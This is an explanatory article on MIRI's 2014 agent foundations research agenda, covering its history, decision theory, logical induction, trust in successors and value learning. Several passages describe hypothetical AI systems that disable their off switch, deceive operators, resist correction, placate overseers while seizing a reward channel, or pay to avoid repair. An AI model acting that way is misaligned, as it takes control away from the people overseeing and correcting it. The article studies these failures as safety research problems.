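# MIRI's 2014 technical agenda for agent foundations, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein

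## Why MIRI wrote a technical agenda, and what it argued (2013 to 2014)

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals well, which researchers hope will help people build artificial intelligence (AI) safely. The field takes its name from a research programme that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2014 and that MIRI retitled in 2016. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014; hereafter "the agenda") argued that researchers should answer certain theoretical questions before anyone builds a system smarter than people, and identified six areas where work could start at once.

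### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first four years it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. As it grew it turned to outreach, which took up most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and taught courses in rational thinking.

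In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it had passed the courses to a separate organisation and the Summit to Singularity University, and would now do only research. It doubted that more outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had also begun doing outreach, with a university prestige that MIRI could not match.

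MIRI wanted to do mathematical research towards "Friendly AI", its name at the time for a self-improving system that stays stable as it improves and has humane values. It divided the open problems into philosophical ones, which nobody could yet state clearly, such as what people would want on reflection, and mathematical ones, which researchers could state exactly. It hoped to turn the philosophical problems into mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had done with information in 1948.

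The mathematical problems also had practical advantages. Good philosophical or strategic research was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician could work on a well-defined problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. MIRI pointed to a draft result on its blog that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on within hours. These reasons concern what a small organisation could get done, and they leave open whether the mathematical part of the problem was also the most important.

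MIRI tested the plan in five workshops during 2013, which drew 35 researchers, most of them graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers. At the end of the year, it still had only one researcher among its five full-time staff. According to MIRI, the people it most wanted as collaborators often complained that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading.

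By mid-2014, MIRI had another reason to write down its technical agenda. It reported in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that AI researchers had started to take the subject seriously and to ask what the technical programme was and what their students could do about it. MIRI had also found that newcomers to its workshops could contribute little without better introductions, and it promised an overview in the plan.

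### The two authors

Soares and Fallenstein were both recent arrivals at MIRI. In August 2013, Soares, a software engineer at Google with degrees in computer science and economics, began teaching himself mathematical logic, largely from MIRI's list of recommended courses. He studied for slightly under 500 hours in four months, outside his job, and attended a MIRI workshop that December, where he helped Fallenstein with a result about agents that build successors. Soares recalled in 2015 that MIRI offered him a job soon after the workshop. He joined full time in April 2014 and in a little over a year wrote a dozen papers, some with others, including six for the agenda.

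Fallenstein (MIRI later spelled the first name Benya) had a mathematics degree from Vienna and had been researching mathematical models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University while working on MIRI's questions in her spare time. When MIRI (2014) announced in March that it had hired her and Soares, she had already attended four workshops and contributed to several new results. One of her subjects was the Löbian obstacle. A consistent formal system cannot adopt the general rule that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on proofs has difficulty trusting another agent of the same design.

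### Why most goals would set a machine against people

The agenda starts from a prediction about goals, and the prediction is easiest to follow with the standard model of a goal, the utility function. This is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. An agent with a utility function U can compare actions even when it is unsure what they will lead to. For each action *a* it multiplies the number of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

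EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total, its expected utility.

In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein imagined a computer whose goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. The computer would have a reason to remove people because the atoms in their bodies could be used to build more computers, and another because they might try to stop the project. To illustrate the second reason with invented numbers, suppose the computer calculates that it will produce a trillion digits if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off now, and that there is a one in ten chance they will. If it leaves the switch alone, it will produce 900 billion digits on average. If it disables the switch, it will produce 999 billion, because disabling it takes time in which the computer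 could have calculated a billion digits. The computer needs no malice or fear of death to disable the switch, because its goal doesn't take people's wishes into account.

Soares and Fallenstein saw no reason to expect machines to have a lust for power or a sense of fairness. But they argued, following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. They concluded that a "superintelligent" system, one that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, would by default have incentives to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction.

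The scope of this argument depends on three conditions, which the agenda states only briefly. The system has to be capable enough to achieve its goal even if people resist, its goal has to omit or misdescribe something people care about, and it has to behave at least roughly like a maximiser. A modest goal weakens the incentive to acquire resources but does not remove it for a strict maximiser. A machine whose only goal is to compute a thousand digits of π could still use spare hardware to recheck them, because each check slightly raises the probability that they are correct.

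### Three challenges and six areas

Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They drew three challenges from this definition: how to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, since the first version is bound to contain mistakes.

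Each of the six research areas has its own supporting paper. Soares released the papers over several months, and MIRI's web page collecting them, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, dates all six to 2015.

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself. Soares, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.
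- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available. Soares and Fallenstein, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason well about consequences that one has not had time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*.
- Vingean reflection: how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself. Fallenstein and Soares, *Vingean Reflection*.
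- Corrigibility: how to make an agent that cooperates when its makers correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, *Corrigibility*.
- Value learning: how a system can learn what to pursue when nobody can write the goal out in full. Soares, *The Value Learning Problem*.

World-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection all fall under the heading "highly reliable agent designs" and address the challenge of reliability. Reliability got this much space because it yielded the most questions that people could work on in 2014, so the space is little indication of its share of the danger.

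### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein argued that building a system, testing it thoroughly and fixing what goes wrong may not be enough, and cited an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. Bird and Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The winning design used circuit-board tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It produced the oscillation that the test measured, but presumably only while there were computers nearby. The algorithm could not have found this trick in a simulation limited to the features that seemed relevant.

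The radio was harmless, and the experimenters could take the circuit apart to see what had happened. A system that makes plans its programmers cannot imagine might not be harmless or open to this kind of inspection. Soares and Fallenstein argue that for such a system, a record of passed tests, however long, and a feeling that the good behaviour will continue are not enough. One also needs a formal understanding of why the system should behave well outside the test. That means knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Only the second has to wait until somebody has a design, and most of the agenda is an attempt to state the problem precisely.

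The agenda's main analogy, chess, shows what such a statement is good for. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine and saw how gears could do algebra, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. Since no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is free as well, Poe concluded that no mere mechanism could play. He was right that the Turk had a person inside it but wrong about mechanisms. More skill with gears would not have corrected the error, because what he lacked was a way of describing the game.

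In 1950, Shannon described how to choose the best chess move given unlimited computing power. The method lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from those endings, assuming that each player picks the branch that is best for that player, to find the value of every earlier position and the right move. No computer can build the whole tree, so practical programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Programmers can ask whether an estimate is good because the full tree defines the value being estimated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of the ideal solution for general intelligence, which would be impractical to run but would specify what practical methods approximate.

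Chess is a favorable analogy for Soares and Fallenstein's argument because its rules define winning, which gave Shannon an exact problem to idealise. No one has yet stated the exact problem for an agent acting in the world. They readily granted that theory does not always come first in engineering, but argued that it should where mistakes can kill people. They also did not expect the theory to be developed without deliberate effort, because poorly understood methods might well be enough to produce a superintelligent system but not an aligned one.

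### What the agenda left out, and what machines could do instead

Soares and Fallenstein chose the six areas using four criteria, each of which ruled out some topics. Topics had to be tractable, with concrete problems that researchers could work on immediately. This excluded the engineering of smarter-than-human systems, for which no designs existed, and most of the moral philosophy about whose interests such a system should serve. Topics also had to be uncrowded. This excluded program verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification, which Soares and Fallenstein thought absolutely crucial but which already had an active research community.

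Topics also had to bear on alignment in particular, which excluded research that mainly makes AI more capable. It is debatable whether the chosen topics meet this requirement. Soares and Fallenstein concede that some readers would see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, and progress on them could help people build intelligent systems of any kind. They answer that it would help far more with building aligned ones. The chess analogy makes that plausible, but they offer no other evidence.

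Finally, the work had to be something people could not safely delegate to machines. Computer vision and natural language processing failed this test, since an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to improve them. Corrigibility passed most clearly, because nobody should ask a system with incentives to deceive its makers to fix those incentives. The argument is subtler for decision theory and logical uncertainty. People could ask a machine to find better approximations to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. But before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning, they could hardly have asked it to find "good ways to update probabilities", because nobody could have said what would count as success. An indirect approach, in which a merely adequate system works out the theory people would have wanted, has the same problem, since according to the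 agenda people did not know enough to set even that up with confidence.

AI systems now prove hard theorems, so the delegation claim is worth re-examining. One of the clearest cases is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. For decades, no known algorithm beat the textbook running time, proportional to *n*², by more than small factors, and many other results in computer science assumed that no algorithm could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponent to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered. They simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line.

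Few people in 2014 expected delegation on this scale, but it is a kind the agenda allows. The problem had an exact statement long before Claude worked on it, and anyone can confirm the answer without trusting the system that found it. Lean can certify that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a definition of "corrigible" or "good decision" captures what people meant by the word. So the case does not refute the claim, but it does narrow where the claim applies, because once somebody has stated one of the agenda's problems precisely, there is much less reason to reserve the solution for people. One result about running times cannot settle whether AI systems can also be trusted to propose the right statements.

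### The objection that safety and capability must grow together

When Soares announced the agenda on the web forum LessWrong, an early reader suspected that a useful theory of safety could not come before advanced capability, and that the two would have to develop together. The reader thought a programme that neither helped build capable systems nor monitored their development might need revision, and said that even a primitive prototype had been immensely valuable to their own thinking about safety.

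Soares agreed about the prototype, but said that nobody had a generally intelligent one, that it might be a long time before anybody did, and that it seemed imprudent to neglect safety until then. He also returned to the chess example, saying that Shannon's idealised solution was a great advance on Poe even without a machine that could run it. Another participant argued that the human brain is a collection of rules of thumb and ways of learning more of them, with no explicit theory of counterfactuals or logical uncertainty, and asked why a machine should need one. Soares accepted that people could probably reach general intelligence by accumulating such methods, but he feared that nobody could align the resulting system. He asked how one would build a reliable agent even with unlimited computing power, which ought to be easier than building one with limited power.

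The example of the brain is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. It counts against the view that intelligence requires the theory, which Soares did not hold, and does not affect the dispute about alignment. The first reader's point is stronger now than it was in 2014, because Soares's answer relied on the absence of any general system to experiment on, and such systems now exist. His argument about unlimited computing power does not depend on whether they exist.

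In an August 2013 interview with MIRI, Fallenstein said that the work was risky and that anyone who wanted to be sure of avoiding a dead end would choose a topic closer to existing knowledge. She preferred to start anyway, because by the time people understood how advanced AI would work, there might be too little time left to make it safe.

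## Decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in smarter successors

To choose the action with the highest expected utility, an agent has to know what would happen if it took each available action. This is awkward for a deterministic program, because it does only one thing in a given situation, and weighing the alternatives means imagining that it does something it does not do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argued that neither of the two standard decision theories handles this correctly.

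### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs most textbooks use, the agent receives:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, running the same program on the same input. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, judges an action by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on the copy, so the theory uses the same probability *p* that the copy cooperates, whichever action the agent is considering. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average, while defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is more for any *p*. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each. But one program cannot give two outputs on the same input, so the only possible results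 were 3 each and 1 each.

Many decision theorists accept this argument and still think defection is rational. But they can't dismiss the case as too unusual to matter, because the same problem arises with imperfect copies. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked about a copy that does the same thing as the agent only 98% of the time. Cooperating with it earns 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0 = 2.94 on average, and defecting earns 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. Cooperating earns more on average as long as the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%. Programmers who know a system well enough to predict it most of the time are in much the same position as an imperfect copy.

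These sums treat the agent's own choice as evidence about the other player's. Evidential decision theory always treats choices as evidence, and Soares and Fallenstein showed that this can lose an agent a lot of money. In their example, an agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at one of its companies, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He asks the agent for $100 million only in two cases, when there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. An agent that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, including losses from scandals, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

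The copy's choice and the scandal both correlate with the agent's action, but only the copy's choice comes from the same calculation. A good theory would therefore treat the copy's action as changing with the agent's and the scandal as unchanged. Such a theory has to supply what Soares and Fallenstein called a logical counterfactual, an account of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

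### Updateless decision theory

The most promising candidate was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed online in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a complete rule for what to do on each possible observation, and sticks to it whatever it observes. Suppose a blackmailer can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal decision theory would pay after the release, because paying is the smaller loss, so the blackmailer releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never receives the demand. An updateless agent also treats its choice as determining the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a copy or a predictor's model, so it cooperates with its copy.

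An intelligent machine that started with causal decision theory would only partly repair itself. Before anyone copies it, it has a causal reason to commit itself to cooperating, because the copy will inherit the commitment, but it no longer has that reason once the copy exists. Someone who had already taken its original code could therefore blackmail it forever. Soares and Fallenstein calculated that in the extreme case the machine would pay $49 million to avoid being repaired, because it would expect the blackmail either way and would rather be free to pay $100 million than be committed to refusing and lose $150 million.

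Turning Dai's idea into an exact procedure proved difficult. One version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, searching for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome if the program outputs it. It picks the first policy for which it finds such a proof. But in logic, a false statement implies everything. For example, a program might always output "low", even though "medium" would earn more and "high" would earn the most. A formal system can prove that the program does not output "medium", and therefore that if it did, the best outcome would follow. The procedure may then name "medium" as the best choice.

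An agent that runs the procedure on itself avoids this problem, because a proof that it would not choose some policy would make it choose that policy. This does not work for judging other programs or for situations that involve chance. Even when the proofs exist, predicting well can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a machine each name a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they named in dollars if the total is 10 or less. A person who knows that the machine can predict them names 9, and the machine then gets the most by naming 1.

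### Programs that read each other's code

Proofs worked better in a narrower setting, the Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs that can read each other's source code. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed this work at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and published it as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). One of their programs, FairBot, searches for a proof in a formal system *T* that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

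Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "*T* proves *P*", then *T* proves *P*. Let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the derivation in a few lines: FairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates if *T* proves *P*, so *T* proves □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves *P*, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

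If *T* proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too. Unlike a program that checks for exact copies of itself, it can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended the argument to programs that can search for proofs for only a limited time. Even if two such programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so that neither affects the other, one cannot cooperate while the other defects. The result requires that the programs can read each other's source code and that the proofs are short enough, conditions that the agents the agenda was about would often not meet.

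### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a more general rule. Under this rule, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result, given that everything that depends on the function would change with the output.

Their main test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000, and those who take both average $11,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because the prediction depends on the same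 function as the choice. It also recommends refusing to pay in a blackmail case built like the scandal example.

Philosophers including Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis have objected that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, and one can always invent a problem that pays people for reasoning badly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they reason, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They call a problem "fair" if, roughly, the result depends only on the agent's behaviour, and they know of no fair problem where functional decision theory does worse than a rival. They admit that they cannot define fairness exactly. For example, the result of a game that punishes everyone who acts like a particular agent using functional decision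 theory depends only on behaviour, but the game still seems rigged against that agent.

The reply is convincing about Newcomb's problem but strained in another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases. A blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret, which would cost the agent $1 million, unless the agent pays $1,000. She makes the threat only when she predicts payment, but she wrongly predicts it 0.09% of the time. The functional agent refuses even after receiving the threat, and so loses $1 million to avoid paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing because agents that refuse lose $900 on average, while agents that pay lose $1,000. Whether to judge the choice by that average or by the situation the agent is actually in is a dispute about what "rational" means. Someone designing a program that will run many times has more reason to care about the average than a person facing a single threat.

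A more serious gap for the agenda is that functional decision theory assumes the agent already has a map of what depends on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say their main open question is how to discover such a map from observation and experiment. The theory specifies how an agent should use logical counterfactuals but not how to construct them.

### Knowing a machine but not what it will do

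Part of the difficulty is that an agent rarely has time to work out what a program does. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein describe a closed box containing an absurdly complicated Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in through one chute and comes out through one of two others. Ordinary probability theory can describe the uncertainty of someone who does not know which machine is in the box, but not that of someone who has the complete blueprint and still cannot say where the ball will come out. The second person is logically uncertain, as is almost anyone thinking through the consequences of a plan.

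The exclusion follows from the basic law that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, whereas a sensible person who has not done the calculation would give the claim a probability of 10%.

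The standard remedy is to spread probability over complete theories. A complete theory consistently assigns true or false to every sentence of a formal language, and the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the theories in which it is true. The resulting probabilities are coherent: theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and the probability that either of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. A reasoner with limited time can only approximate this by starting with truth assignments that look consistent so far and discarding each one when it finds a contradiction. It also needs a prior, a starting distribution over theories, that a computer can at least approximate.

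Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive prior in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computation can approximate it. The obstacle is the seemingly harmless requirement that a reasoner approach certainty about a true generalisation as it sees more instances of it. If this also holds for generalisations about generalisations, and so on upwards, a coherent prior ends up giving probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. No program can converge on these probabilities, even if it keeps revising its answers forever.

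### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues gave up this property and built their theory on a market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price at which it will buy or sell the share, and that price is its probability for the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to the list of proved sentences.

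The traders are programs whose running time on day *n* may grow only as a polynomial in *n*. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a limited sum until the proof appeared, then make 50 cents every day after that. In general, a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings has a lower limit but no upper limit. Possible value means the value under any assignment of truth values that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices none of these traders can exploit.

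Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists by giving an algorithm for it. Every day the algorithm considers more traders, combines their strategies into one, and looks for prices at which the combined trader would place no orders. It can always find them because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without that condition, no price would work for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents, making it true, and sell it otherwise.

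In the limit, the prices converge to a coherent probability distribution. An earlier algorithm by Demski had also achieved this. The new result was that a logical inductor learns patterns before it can check them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Each case can be proved by running the program, but the runs get longer. The inductor eventually gives the *n*th case a probability close to 1 by day *n*, however long the run would take. For late digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of 10% to each digit if no efficient method predicts them. The algorithm has 12 of the 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed, which is good evidence that the definition is natural.

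The algorithm is nonetheless far from usable. It runs through all efficient strategies by brute force, and there is no computable bound on how long it will take to learn a given pattern. Nobody can direct it to work on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as an ideal to approximate, much as Shannon's full game tree was for chess. They leave it to experiments to determine whether a market with a few fast traders would reason well.

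Logical induction also falls short of what decision theory needed. Once the theorem prover has established what a program outputs, the probability of any other output goes to zero, and the inductor's beliefs about what would follow from another output are not guaranteed to be reasonable.

### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that builds a more intelligent agent, or turns itself into one, faces severe logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. An engineer might use existing methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but nobody can check the general's decisions in advance, because anyone who could predict them all would already be as good a general. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and used the term Vingean reflection for reasoning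 that respects it.

In the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* (2015), reproduced in MIRI's announcement *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares say that expected utility maximisation does not respect the principle. They instead studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They did not expect real machines to rely entirely on proof, but a proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing them, and they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

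Löb's theorem helped FairBot, but it is an obstacle to trusting a successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a system *T* that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule with the same *T*.

1. The agent cannot predict which action *b* the successor will take, but it knows from the design that *T* will have proved "*b* is safe".
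2. To approve the successor, it must get from "*T* proves that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe". So *T* must prove □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every *b*.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves Safe(*b*) for every *b*.

Approval would therefore require *T* to prove every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. If *T* can also prove that one of them is unsafe, it is inconsistent.

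One partial solution is for the agent to use a stronger system than its successor. Let *T*₁ be *T* with the added assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that reasons in *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*, and an agent that reasons in a still stronger *T*₂ can approve one that uses *T*₁. But each generation then has a weaker system than the one before, so a chain that starts at *T*₁₀ ends after ten replacements. Other schemes let every generation use an equally strong system, but some of these lead to procrastination. For example, an agent that has to press a button once, at any time, can put it off by reasoning that its successor will press it. If every successor reasons the same way, none of them ever presses the button.

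Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar implemented the first kind of escape in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is higher-order logic, which cannot by itself establish that everything it proves is true. They added an assumption from set theory, that there is a set large enough to serve as a model of the whole logic. This let their program derive "if HOL proves this statement, the statement holds" inside HOL4, an existing proof assistant. With an infinite series of such assumptions, they extended the method to a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. The work shows that a machine can carry out this reasoning in full detail, but the extra strength still comes from assumptions accepted without proof. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents that improve themselves, cites both this paper and *Vingean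 Reflection*.

Trust can also be probabilistic rather than certain. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list strong self-trust as a property of logical inductors, which learn to expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones. But this is trust in the same reasoner's future beliefs, while a successor may have a different design and will take actions as well as hold beliefs.

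Similar logic also limits what people can expect of a system they trust. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that judges whether programs always halt and may answer "don't know". They write a program that queries the system about the program's own code. If the system answers that the program halts, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts at once. A system that never makes a false claim cannot answer that the program halts, so the program does halt. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can therefore prove that the program halts, although the system can never give that answer.

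Under their strict definitions, one false answer makes a system inaccurate, and one easy problem that it can never solve makes it less than human-level. The program is also artificial, so the theorem has little bearing on everyday work, though they prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities. The theorem does show that the person's advantage comes from assuming that the system is accurate, just as *T*₁ assumes that *T* is. The system cannot safely build that assumption into itself.

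In practice, a self-modifying system can do a lot without such an assumption if something simpler checks each change. *Vingean Reflection* divided an agent into a suggester, which may use any method to propose an action together with a proof, and a verifier, which only checks the proof. Amin (2026) describes working software with much the same division in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Her system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change the interpreter's own rules. A person or a language model proposes a change and attaches a proof. The change takes effect only if the proof checker Lean accepts the proof, which must show that the new rules add to the old ones without changing what they already did. Amin's system accepted a rule that makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3.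 It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result.

The checker never has to prove its own soundness, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise at that point. It returns if the system tries to replace the checker. Amin allows changes to the rules for admitting changes, but only through another check one level up, and she lists the theory of such repeated steps among the open questions. Her proofs establish that old programs still give the same results, which is much easier to state exactly than the agenda's goal of a successor that will do what its makers would want. Nobody has yet given an exact definition of that goal.

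## World-models, value learning and agents that accept correction

The agenda's other three areas concern what a system pursues and whether people can correct it. Realistic world-models, which Soares and Fallenstein placed under reliable agent design, come first because an agent can pursue a goal reliably only if it can identify the things the goal is about in its own model of the world.

### An agent outside its world

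In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn from observation. A predictor receives a bit (0 or 1) each turn from an unknown environment and has to guess the next. Solomonoff induction starts with every computer program that could be producing the bits. A program that takes *n* bits to write down gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation the predictor discards the programs that got it wrong and uses the weights of the rest to predict the next bit. If some computable process generates the bits, the predictor's probabilities converge on the true ones.

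Marcus Hutter extended this in 2000 to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. Each observation now includes a reward. AIXI considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of turns ahead, averages the reward of each sequence over the surviving programs, and takes the first action of the best one. No computer can run either method in full. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) wrote that if real agents faced the problem Hutter stated, building a general intelligence would only be a matter of approximating AIXI. But he thought that they face a different problem, for two reasons.

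First, AIXI is not part of the world it models. It interacts with that world only by receiving observations and sending out actions. Soares described a game that this set-up cannot express. A box holds ten prizes and allows each agent one, but an agent that does a very long calculation can crack the box open and take them all. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A real computer produces heat when it calculates, but AIXI's calculations have no physical effects.

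Limiting the agent to programs that take at most *t* steps per turn does not help, because the agent itself needs more than *t* steps to run through them all. Any program that simulates a world containing the agent therefore exceeds the limit, and the agent assigns its own existence a probability of zero. A real agent has to reason about a world too large for it to compute, which is one reason the agenda also needed a theory of logical uncertainty.

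*Embedded Agency* (2019) later surveyed, still informally, the obstacles to good reasoning by agents inside their environments. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since proposed a mathematical approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained on the alignment research podcast AXRP in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

### Cameras and diamonds

Soares's other reason was that AIXI's score depends only on what it observes. He imagined an agent whose input is a video stream and whose reward depends on smiling human faces appearing in it. Such an agent could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people hand out the rewards instead, they can punish the agent for trying to seize the reward channel, but a sufficiently capable agent would then placate them while it looked for a way to take the channel permanently. The argument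 applies to agents that are extremely good at earning reward, since a weaker one might never find an easier method than doing the intended task.

Scoring the agent on what actually happens would avoid this, but then the goal has to refer to things in the agent's model of the world. Soares chose the goal of making diamond to keep moral philosophy out of the problem. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal at least seems to have an exact definition.

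*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system whose programmers wrote a tool to find atoms in its first model of physics. The system then develops a better model, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so all the futures the system considers likely appear to contain no diamond and score the same. The system's behaviour now depends on the tiny probability it still gives to a universe with indivisible carbon atoms. A chemist would still recognise carbon in the new model, as a nucleus with six protons. Ontology identification is the problem of reliably translating concepts such as carbon between models, including into theories of physics that nobody has thought of yet. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that the programmers may not know what their own universe is ultimately made of either.

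Soares suggested that a system might use its ordinary methods for inferring causes to work out what its training labels describe, and reinterpret the labels whenever its model of the world improved. He thought formalising this would require new ideas.

### Learning what to value

Most goals are much harder to define than diamond. Soares considered a superintelligent system told to find a process that removes cancer cells without harming the patient. The goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

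Soares accepted that such an intelligent system could know what its makers meant, but said it would act on their intentions only if they had built it to do so. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

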